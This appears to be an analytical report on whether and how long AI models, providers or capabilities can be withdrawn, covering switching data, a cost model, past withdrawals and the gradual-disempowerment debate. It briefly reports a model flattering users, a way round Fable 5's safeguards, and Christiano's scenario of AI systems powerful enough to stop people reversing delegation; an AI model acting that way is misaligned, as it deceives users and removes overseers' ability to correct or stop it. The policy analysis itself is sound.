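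The overlap has grown since. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI at all. The first two shares add up to 28.6 points more than the third, so at least 28.6% of the firms, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both. Ramp's customers are more likely to use AI than most US businesses, though. The Census Bureau finds that only about a quarter of US businesses use it.

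Market shares have also moved quickly. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year while OpenAI's hardly changed, VentureBeat (2026) reports. (Both shares jumped about seven points in May, which suggests that Ramp changed its method, so the April and October figures aren't comparable.) But few firms seem to have replaced one provider with the other. In January, Anthropic and OpenAI were each losing about 4% of their business customers a month, and Ramp concluded that Anthropic was growing because OpenAI's customers were adding a second provider.

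A company that pays two providers can't necessarily replace one with the other, because its engineers may use one model and its sales team another, with neither team ready to switch. Siddhant Sethi of the marketing agency White Rivers Media calls most companies "model-polygamous, not model-portable" in exchange4media's *Anthropic restrictions expose a new risk* (2026). Still, a company with two contracts has already done the purchasing and probably the security review.

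Individual developers often try models and drop them. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within a month, according to the investor Tunguz (2025). Many of those users were probably just testing, so the figure is evidence that developers know how to reach alternatives, but not that they could move a finished product to another model.

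Surveys by companies that sell AI tools make switching look harder. In Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, 89% of 500 US executives said they could change AI vendors within four weeks. But two-thirds had tried, and only 42% of those called it smooth. Zapier sells software that makes switching easier, so it benefits from a finding that switching is hard. The other 58% includes both migrations that failed and those that took more effort than expected, which are very different outcomes for a firm that has just lost its model.

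### Customers who were cut off

Better evidence comes from customers who had no choice. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding tool that offered several companies' models, less than a week's notice that it was ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of Claude 3.x models. Other companies hosted the same models, but Windsurf could not get enough capacity from them in time, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf stopped offering the models to free and trial users unless they used their own Anthropic accounts, and it cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

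Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI reportedly planned to buy Windsurf, and also mentioned limited computing resources, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and by 16 July all paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf stayed in business throughout, but its product was worse for about six weeks.

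In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed users in China that it would block API traffic from unsupported regions starting 9 July, which gave them about two weeks' notice, Daily Sabah reports. Chinese rivals responded within a day or so. Baidu offered to match new customers' OpenAI usage with free tokens, Alibaba offered 22 million tokens and Zhipu AI offered 150 million, according to TechNode (2024). Baidu advertised free migration but charged for adjusting prompts, further training and custom development, which are often the expensive part. Even so, a customer who loses one provider can expect that provider's rivals to pay part of the switching cost, which would not happen if every provider had to stop offering the capability.

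Withdrawing a model from some customers while others keep it is hard to enforce. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from China and other restricted regions kept using Claude, for example through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore barred any organisation more than 50% owned by companies from those regions, wherever it operates. To apply the rule, Anthropic has to find out who owns its customers, which shell companies can hide.

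### What rivals gained while Fable 5 was offline

The only detailed figures on where developers went during the suspension come from OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compares each developer's share of the tokens in users' prompts.

| Developer | 9–15 June, when Fable 5 came out | 23–29 June, Fable 5 offline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% |
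| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), maker of GLM | 0% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% |

GLM may have taken Anthropic's customers, as *Quantitative Analysis* concludes, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension began, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and people usually rush to test a cheap new model. MiniMax lost more of its share than Anthropic did, although nobody had suspended its models. Total traffic was also growing, so at the end of June Anthropic still handled about a fifth more tokens than in the week before Fable 5's release.

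Spending data show no loss for Anthropic. In June, the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). This index counts any firm that pays anything, so it would miss a firm that halved its use but kept its subscription. But Anthropic's annualized revenue also grew, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures that Willison (2026) quotes.

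Most firms didn't need the best model. Constantin's *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark. Yet in the month after it came back, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. It cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and few customers thought the difference was worth paying for. When a government withdraws the leading model, users can therefore lose much less than its benchmark lead suggests.

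OpenAI's clearest gains came later, after it released GPT-5.6 in July. On his blog, Willison (2026) argued that OpenAI was winning users because nobody knew whether Fable 5 would stay in Anthropic's subscriptions. By then the uncertainty came from Anthropic, which was short of computing capacity.

### Capacity for everyone who switches

Windsurf was only one customer, yet other hosts could not supply it within a week. If millions of people had to leave a provider on the same day, its rivals might not have enough computers to serve them.

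Suppose four providers of equal size each run at 80% of their capacity. If one stops, the other three have room for only three-quarters of its traffic, even if they leave nothing spare for busy hours. They would have to ration access. Windsurf removed free users first, and other providers would probably do the same to protect their revenue. A small clinic on a free plan would then lose access before a large, paying advertising agency.

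Providers already ration their best models. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic let subscribers use only half their normal allowance on it (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). Anthropic had planned to remove the model from subscriptions altogether, which Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes to concern about capacity. Competition from GPT-5.6 Sol helped persuade Anthropic to keep it.

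A provider that withdraws one model can run an older one on the same chips, so this kind of withdrawal needs little new capacity. A shortage arises when a whole provider stops and its rivals can't use its chips. Most AI developers rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, as the AI Now Institute points out in a critical account of the industry. A cloud company could in principle lease the idle chips to a rival, but it would first have to settle the contracts, and the rival might have to adapt its software to different hardware. If a customer's main and backup providers use the same cloud, a fault there could also take down both.

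### Exit plans for banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and similar financial firms to have an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. Under Article 28, firms must be able to stop using the service without disrupting their business or harming their clients. They must also test and review the plan, and identify another supplier or a way to do the work themselves. The rule would probably cover a model that helps decide loan applications but not one that drafts marketing emails.

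A bank that follows the rule should know which of its critical services use a model and what would replace that model. Several US agencies did not know this about Claude. But each bank plans alone, so if 500 banks name the same backup provider, their plans could all fail on the same day for lack of capacity, even though each may look sound. If every provider had to stop, the only remaining option would be to do the work in-house.

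The Act could even slow an urgent withdrawal. Under Article 30, contracts for critical functions must provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running. This protects a bank in a commercial dispute, but a developer that has found a dangerous flaw needs to shut the service down at once. To allow that, the contract would need an exception, or a government order would have to override it.

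### A defect in one model and a danger in all of them

Withdrawing a model causes little disruption when users have substitutes, but dangerous users can switch to them too. Whether that switching defeats the purpose of the withdrawal depends on what is wrong with the model.

If ten million people ask a model about their medicines, and a mistake in its training makes it recommend a dangerous dose to one in 100,000 of them each month, it harms 100 people a month. If rival models make the same mistake a tenth as often, that number falls to ten when the developer withdraws the model and everyone moves to a rival. Good substitutes help because users who switch are both safer and better served. GPT-4o's flattery was mostly this kind of problem, since OpenAI could move people to models that flattered them less.

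A provider might withdraw a model that a hundred criminals use to break into hospital networks, when two rival models can help them equally well and are just as easy to trick. If 95 of the criminals move to a rival within a week, the withdrawal stops five, while ten million other users go through the trouble of switching. Criminals may also find switching easier than legitimate users do, because they can paste the same request into another chatbot, whereas a company may have dozens of prompts to test and a review to pass.

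Many cases fall between these two. For example, several models may have a dangerous ability while only one has safeguards that fail. Withdrawing that model works as long as the others' safeguards hold, but it gives attackers a reason to start testing those safeguards.

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about which case applied. Anthropic argued that other models, including GPT-5.5, could already do what worried the government. But Fable 5 was the stronger model overall, so a broader way around its safeguards might have given attackers help that GPT-5.5 could not provide.

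Before ordering a withdrawal, a regulator can test whether the best remaining models can also do the dangerous task. If they can, requiring every provider to block such requests would probably achieve more than removing one model, and it would not disrupt other users' work. If only the leading model can do the task, withdrawing it gives people time to prepare until rivals catch up. A few months may be enough to repair vulnerable software but are unlikely to be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

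### What withdrawing a capability would take

No provider has a good commercial reason to give up a capability alone. At least half of the AI-buying firms in Ramp's data already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if one withdrew a capability, these firms could move much of their spending to the other the same day. Providers could agree to withdraw it together, but that may break competition law unless a government orders or approves the agreement.

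One government's order would not be enough to withdraw a capability either. In the last week of June, Chinese developers' models handled about two-thirds of the traffic on OpenRouter. That share overstates their importance to American companies, because only 5.8% of the businesses on Ramp that paid for AI that month used platforms like OpenRouter, and 96.4% of those also used OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp. But these figures come from a market in which American models are available. If the US withdrew a capability from all American models, many customers would look for it in Chinese ones, so the two governments would have to act together.

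Even that would leave open-weight models available. GLM-5.2's licence lets anyone copy, change and sell it, and Z.ai can't take back the copies. Open-weight models produced 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that Tunguz could classify in mid-2026. Governments could order cloud companies to stop hosting these models, which would end most business use because large models need expensive hardware. But a criminal group with its own hardware and a copy of a model could keep using it. Law-abiding users would then lose nearly all the value of the capability, while some of the people the ban was meant to stop would still have it.

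A complete withdrawal of an ability is possible only before an open-weight model has it. Ramp remarks in passing that open-source models are "only a few months behind" the best ones, but it gives no measurement, and the gap probably differs between abilities. If Ramp's estimate is roughly right, governments would have a few months after a dangerous ability first appears to reach an agreement that covers every provider and stops developers from releasing the weights of models that have it. After that, they would have to rely on other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and fixing the software that attackers target.

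## How long after release withdrawal stays feasible

A developer that controls every copy of a model can always switch it off, but withdrawal may eventually become economically or politically infeasible. It is economically infeasible when it would cost more than the harm it avoids. It is politically infeasible when the people able to order it refuse to, or order it but can't keep it in force.

A withdrawal can be well worth doing and still not be feasible. Suppose switching off a model would cost its users $1 billion and prevent an expected $50 billion of damage from cyberattacks. The users know what they are losing and will complain, while the people the attacks would have hurt don't know they were in danger.

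### A simple cost model

One formula covers the main costs:

C = N × v × t × q + M + R

N is the number of users, and v is what the product is worth to each of them per month. They get an equally good replacement after t months, and until then they lose a share q of the product's value. If they have nothing to switch to in the meantime, q is 1. M is the cost of migration, and R is the cost of rebuilding lost staff and skills.

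Brynjolfsson and colleagues supply the first two numbers for American consumers in March 2026: about 115 million adult users and an average value of $124.50 a month. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted 19 days, or about 0.625 months. If every chatbot had disappeared for that long, the loss would have been:

115 million × $124.50 × 0.625 × 1 = about $9 billion

With a substitute that keeps 90% of the value, q falls to 0.1 and the loss to about $0.9 billion.

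The other two terms in the table rest on assumptions. The first is that, if a substitute exists, 10,000 applications the size of the imaginary customer-support system described earlier have to move, at about $85,000 each. The second is that, if every chatbot disappears for a year, companies have to recruit and train 100,000 people at $10,000 each.

| Withdrawal | Lost use | Migration | Rebuilding | Total |
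|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days, substitute keeps 90% of the value | $0.9 billion | $0.85 billion | None | $1.7 billion |
| 19 days, no substitute | $9 billion | None | None | $9 billion |
| One year, substitute keeps 90% of the value | $17 billion | $0.85 billion | None | $18 billion |
| One year, no substitute | $172 billion | None | $1 billion | $173 billion |

Migration makes up half the cost of the short withdrawal with a substitute but only a twentieth of the cost of the year-long one. A government could save customers the cost of migrating by announcing a credible end date, so they would know they could wait.

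Even the larger sums are small compared with the cost of a catastrophe. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, a withdrawal that loses $9 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the pandemic by more than about one in 1,100. For the $1.7 billion withdrawal, the threshold is about one in 5,700. Nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely, but if a flaw makes a pandemic noticeably more likely, a short withdrawal will almost certainly be worth the cost.

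### How quickly the limit approaches

Suppose the cost of a withdrawal is C₀ today and grows at a steady rate g, so that after T years it is C₀e^(gT). If the harm avoided, H, stays the same, withdrawal remains worthwhile until the two are equal:

T = ln(H/C₀) / g

According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the total value of AI tools to American consumers grew by 58% between July 2025 and July 2026. The formula assumes continuous growth, so g is ln 1.58, or 0.457. If the harm is ten times today's cost, T is ln 10 divided by 0.457, or about five years. Each further tenfold increase in the harm adds another five years, so T is about ten years for a harm 100 times today's cost.

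That growth slowed sharply, though. The total rose from $116 billion to $172 billion in the first eight months, an annualized rate of 81%, and then to $183 billion in the next four, an annualized rate of 20%.

| Harm avoided, compared with today's cost | T at 81% growth | T at 58% growth | T at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |
| Ten times | 3.9 years | 5.0 years | 13 years |
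| 100 times | 7.8 years | 10 years | 25 years |

New users can't keep driving this growth for long. In May 2026, 62% of working-age adults already used AI, so reaching the rest would increase the number of users by only about 61%, or roughly one more year of growth at 58%. After that, the cost of withdrawal can keep rising only if each user values AI more.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of users use AI every week, but only a quarter use it every day. Frequent users want far more money to give AI up, so the cost of a withdrawal could rise steeply if weekly users became daily ones, even if the number of users stayed the same.

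### What the model leaves out

The figures for lost use cover only consumers, not companies. The model also treats the harm avoided as fixed, which is often wrong. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, twice as many users means about twice as many victims. When the harm grows at its own rate, h, the formula becomes:

T = ln(H₀/C₀) / (g − h)

If the harm from a model grows as fast as the cost of withdrawing it, a withdrawal that is worthwhile today remains worthwhile indefinitely. The deadline matters most for flaws that a few attackers exploit, because the damage they do depends little on how many law-abiding people use the model. In those cases, the harm that withdrawal prevents may even shrink. For example, if an open-weight model can do the same dangerous task six months later, keeping the first model switched off after that prevents very little and costs as much as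 before.

Researchers disagree about whether migration will get easier or harder. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that companies can leave an AI provider more easily than an ordinary software supplier, because several providers offer comparable models and the company keeps its own code. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) warns of "software production lock-in", in which a company fits its tests, tools and staff skills to one model or agent platform and comes to depend on it to make software at all.

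The evidence so far supports the more optimistic view when only one model is withdrawn, because prompts mostly carry over to new models. The warning seems more relevant to the loss of a whole provider, as when Pentagon staff lost the agents they had built with Claude.

The formula also assumes that somebody can pay for rebuilding. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of how people's skills change as AI improves, gives a reason to doubt this. In the model, people relearn a skill at a speed that depends on how much of it they still have. When almost none is left, recovery is too slow to notice, so a society that has handed a skill over completely can't get it back by policy alone. R would then have no upper limit.

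That result follows from the choice of equation. People can also relearn from textbooks, recordings and foreign colleagues, so a lost skill could be restored, though it would probably take years. In a simulation of the same model with highly capable AI, reserving 20% of tasks for people working without it preserved 92% more skill than having no such rule. Nobody has tested this on a real workforce.

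### Withdrawals compared by age

The table orders the main cases by how long the product had been available or how long the customer had been using it.

| Case | Age | Notice | Time to complete | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft | 16 hours | None | Immediate | Permanent |
| Claude Fable 5, US order | Three days | None | Same day | Back after 19 days |
| DeepSeek R1, Italy | Ten days | None | Immediate order | No end date, but people can run copies |
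| ChatGPT, Italy | Four months | None | One day | Back after 28 days |
| Claude, Pentagon | Eight to 15 months | Up to six months | About seven months | Removed after the deadline |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | 15 months | None | Same day | Back for paying users within five days |
| Claude Code, Microsoft engineers | 15 months | 47 days | 47 days planned | Copilot named as the substitute |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days | On the announced date | Permanent so far |
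| Grok, Malaysia and Indonesia | More than two years | None | Immediate | Back after 12 and 22 days |
| Replika's erotic role-play | More than five years | None | Within days | Partly restored after seven weeks |

A product's age alone explains little about whether a company can withdraw it. OpenAI failed to keep GPT-4o out of ChatGPT when the model was 15 months old but succeeded six months later, when far fewer people used it.

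The lasting removals of tools that people used for work all came with a substitute and some time to switch. No tool used heavily at work has been withdrawn for many months with neither notice nor a substitute, so nobody yet knows how people would react.

The cases are also a biased sample, because companies and governments tend to attempt a withdrawal when they expect it to succeed. An official who privately decides that a withdrawal is impossible leaves no record of a failed attempt. TikTok, a video app with Chinese owners, is a rare exception, because the US government publicly committed to a ban and then didn't enforce it.

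### The TikTok law

TikTok said it had 170 million users in the United States. That is more than the 115 million American adults who used any AI tool in March 2026, although TikTok's count also includes teenagers.

In April 2024, large majorities in Congress passed a law giving TikTok's owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the American business. If ByteDance missed the deadline, app stores and hosting companies that kept the app available could be fined up to $5,000 per user. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data through TikTok or influence what they watched. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline.

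TikTok shut itself down in the United States on the night of 18 January 2025 and came back the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised more time. On 20 January, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the delay four times. A joint venture led by non-Chinese investors took over the American business on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%.

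A law that both parties supported and the Supreme Court upheld kept TikTok offline for about half a day. The threat of fines kept the app out of Apple's and Google's stores for longer, almost four weeks, until the government assured the companies that they would not be punished. But anyone who already had TikTok could keep using it.

The TikTok ban failed even though viewers had good substitutes. Instagram and YouTube offered similar short videos, so the economic loss to most viewers would probably have been modest, but many people still wanted TikTok. The long notice period also contributed to the failure, because it gave users and video-makers time to organise and put the deadline one day before a new president took office.

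Withdrawing an AI model could be easier in some ways than banning TikTok. The public had seen no clear example of the harm that lawmakers feared from TikTok, whereas a model that had just helped someone shut down a hospital would be much harder to defend. ByteDance could satisfy the law by selling, and the threat of a ban did eventually produce a sale, but a dangerous model would be just as dangerous under a new owner. An AI developer that agreed with the order could also switch off its own servers without help from app stores.

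If the developer resisted, however, the TikTok case suggests that enforcing a law ordering withdrawal would be harder than passing it. Officials would have to keep enforcing it for as long as the flaw remained, perhaps through an election, and each new official could decide that users' interest in keeping the product matters more than the flaw.

### How soon flaws come to light

Withdrawal is easiest in the first few weeks, so it matters how many dangerous flaws people find by then. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives three examples of failures that testing missed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became erratic in long conversations. Google's Gemini image generator mishandled historical figures. A tool from the medical software company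 Epic, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), missed two-thirds of cases.

The table adds approximate discovery times for these three and for five other flaws.

| Product | Flaw | Time from release to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Toxic output | Within 16 hours |
| Galactica | Invented facts | Within three days |
| Claude Fable 5 | A way round its safeguards | Within three days |
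| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery | About three days |
| Bing chatbot | Hostile replies in long chats | Within ten days |
| Gemini image generator | Historically false pictures of people | Within three weeks |
| GPT-4o | Failure to recognise signs of delusion | About 15 months, when OpenAI acknowledged it |
| Epic's sepsis tool | Missed two-thirds of cases | At least 30 months |

People found six of the eight flaws within three weeks, when few companies could have built much on the product. But those six include flaws that anyone could spot by using the product for an afternoon. The sepsis tool looked accurate in testing partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do when they suspect sepsis. To find the error, researchers had to compare thousands of the tool's warnings with what happened to the patients. One of their hospitals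 was using the tool by December 2018, and they published the result in June 2021.

The time it took to discover GPT-4o's flaw is less certain, because OpenAI changed the model several times after its release. If an update caused the flaw, it began after the release. Users and journalists had also reported delusions before OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o was failing to recognise them.

The list probably makes discovery look faster than it is. Flaws that nobody has found yet can't be on it, and models released in 2026 are too new for any of their flaws to have taken two years to find. Fable 5 also shows that a flaw found early may not be the most serious one. Anthropic classed the technique that led to the suspension as a minor way round the model's safeguards, rather than a "universal" one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Researchers had found no universal one by 30 June, three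 weeks after the model's release, but they still could.

The two harms that took longest to discover were both to the product's own users or patients, and such harm becomes visible only after many people have used the product. As more people use it, withdrawing it becomes more costly but also prevents more harm, so a late withdrawal can still be worthwhile. A flaw that helps attackers could stay hidden just as long, for example if only a rare sequence of requests triggers it. That would be the worst case, because many people would by then depend on the model, but withdrawing it would prevent no more harm than if few people did.

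### Estimates for three kinds of withdrawal

These estimates are judgements based on the cost model and the cases. The estimates for capabilities are the least certain, since no government has tried to withdraw a capability.

| What users lose | Economically feasible | Politically feasible |
|---|---|---|
| One model, with sound rivals | For its whole life, usually 12 to 20 months | For its whole life, if the developer cooperates |
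| One provider's models | For at least 15 months, if customers get about seven months to move | For at least as long with one customer, but uncertain across a whole economy |
| AI chatbots from every provider | Only if each day avoids more than about $0.5 billion of harm | Probably for a few weeks, unless the danger is obvious |

A single model is seldom in use long enough to become impossible to withdraw. Its provider will replace it within two years, and customers have to be ready for that. Withdrawal is more likely to become impossible if a flaw appears in every version a provider has released, because customers who have moved from one model to the next for five years may have been cutting staff and adding software all that time.

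The 15-month figure for a provider is based on the Pentagon's order to remove Claude, which came about that long after it approved Claude for classified networks. Withdrawal may well stay feasible for longer, but no comparable case shows this. The limit could be much shorter if customers had to stop using the product immediately.

The figure of a few weeks in the last row is based on the orders against Fable 5 and against ChatGPT in Italy, which held for 19 and 28 days despite opposition. The daily threshold of $0.5 billion is the $183 billion a year divided by 365, so it covers only American consumers.

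### Whether dependence removes the option to stop

Some researchers expect people to rely on AI so heavily that stopping it is no longer a practical choice. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described one way this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another, in which no AI system has to seek power for itself. Their combined argument runs roughly as follows:

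1. AI does more and more work better or more cheaply than people, so companies and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.
2. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, sometimes before it can do the job.
3. Harm builds up while many people are getting richer, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.
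4. A country that slows down alone falls behind economically and militarily.
5. The institutions that could order a stop come to depend on AI as well. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI profits, for instance, has less reason to listen to its citizens.
6. Eventually, society could not recover if many AI systems failed at once.

Christiano adds that fixing small failures quickly may remove the warnings that would have persuaded people to act, and that reducing dependence on fragile machines "might itself be very expensive". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. In that scenario, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing the change.

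Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have much longer to correct mistakes. Their argument has five steps:

1. Most of AI's effects come when organisations put it to use, which happens long after a laboratory invents something.
2. Organisations change slowly, and they are slowest where mistakes are dangerous.
3. An AI system has to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with more important ones, and one that behaves badly gets shut down and redesigned.
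4. Engineers can build in ways to stop, such as actions that people can undo and circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit.
5. Problems therefore tend to appear while people can still fix them.

For the second step, Narayanan and Kapoor point to about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite an estimate that generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours in August 2024. Bick and his co-authors found a higher share, 6.3%, for spring 2026, but that is still low enough to support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

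The best evidence on the other side is the Pentagon, which was using Claude to help rank targets in a war about 15 months after approving it for classified networks. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so the case doesn't contradict them, but their reassurance doesn't cover one of the most dangerous uses of AI.

They also dispute the claim that careful companies lose. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But they accept that social media did not reward careful companies, because harm was hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow. A chatbot that gradually makes some users more isolated seems closer to social media than to a car that hits a pedestrian.

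Narayanan and Kapoor treat the slow electrification of factories as evidence that AI will also take decades to spread. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that by 1940 no government could have withdrawn electricity, even though people had adopted it slowly. Slow adoption leaves more time to stop, but this helps only if the danger becomes clear and someone acts during that time.

The best reply from Narayanan and Kapoor's side is that people made electricity safer without withdrawing it. Regulators recalled dangerous appliances, and engineers put fuses in houses. If AI dangers mostly come from particular products, dependence on AI as a whole may never matter. The removal of GPT-4o and the removal of Claude from civilian agencies fit this view, since users lost one product and kept the rest. The reply fails if the danger comes from something all capable models share, or if handing over decisions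 is itself the problem, as Kulveit and colleagues worry.

Later responses narrowed the disagreement. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was changing the labour market slowly but argued that its risks were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that their argument about slow adoption had never applied to misuse, since an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to reorganise.

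Slow adoption means that withdrawing a new model stays easy for a while, but the danger may still arrive quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting access gains at most a few months, because open-weight models soon catch up. They would rather spend money on defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

They are right that a withdrawal can't replace such defences, but they concede that the US government has been bad at investing in them. Where the defences don't exist yet, a temporary withdrawal may be the only quick way to gain time to build them.

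*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to the original essay, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. The criticism is fair, because steady percentage growth also starts slowly. At 58% a year, a cost of $1 billion is still under $3 billion after two years but almost $100 billion after ten. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safety rules could come too late if people adopted AI for consequential tasks very quickly, and they call the speed of adoption key to track. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that institutions will have to react quickly to effects that nobody can predict.

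*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose the option to stop using AI, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A financial crash or a chip shortage could give institutions a chance to catch up. But an interruption would not by itself bring back lost staff, because companies could keep using the models they already had.

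*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a middle position. It agrees that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical means to switch off an AI system and still be unable to do so in practice, because it has no workable alternative. But it considers this avoidable if organisations keep independent fallbacks, human experts and tested transition plans.

Regular drills could show which side is closer to the truth. A hospital or tax office could switch off its AI tools for one day each year and record what share of its normal work it still completes. If the share stays about the same while AI use grows, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence is probably justified there. If the share falls every year, the organisation is losing its ability to stop using AI, and it will learn this while the AI is still available.
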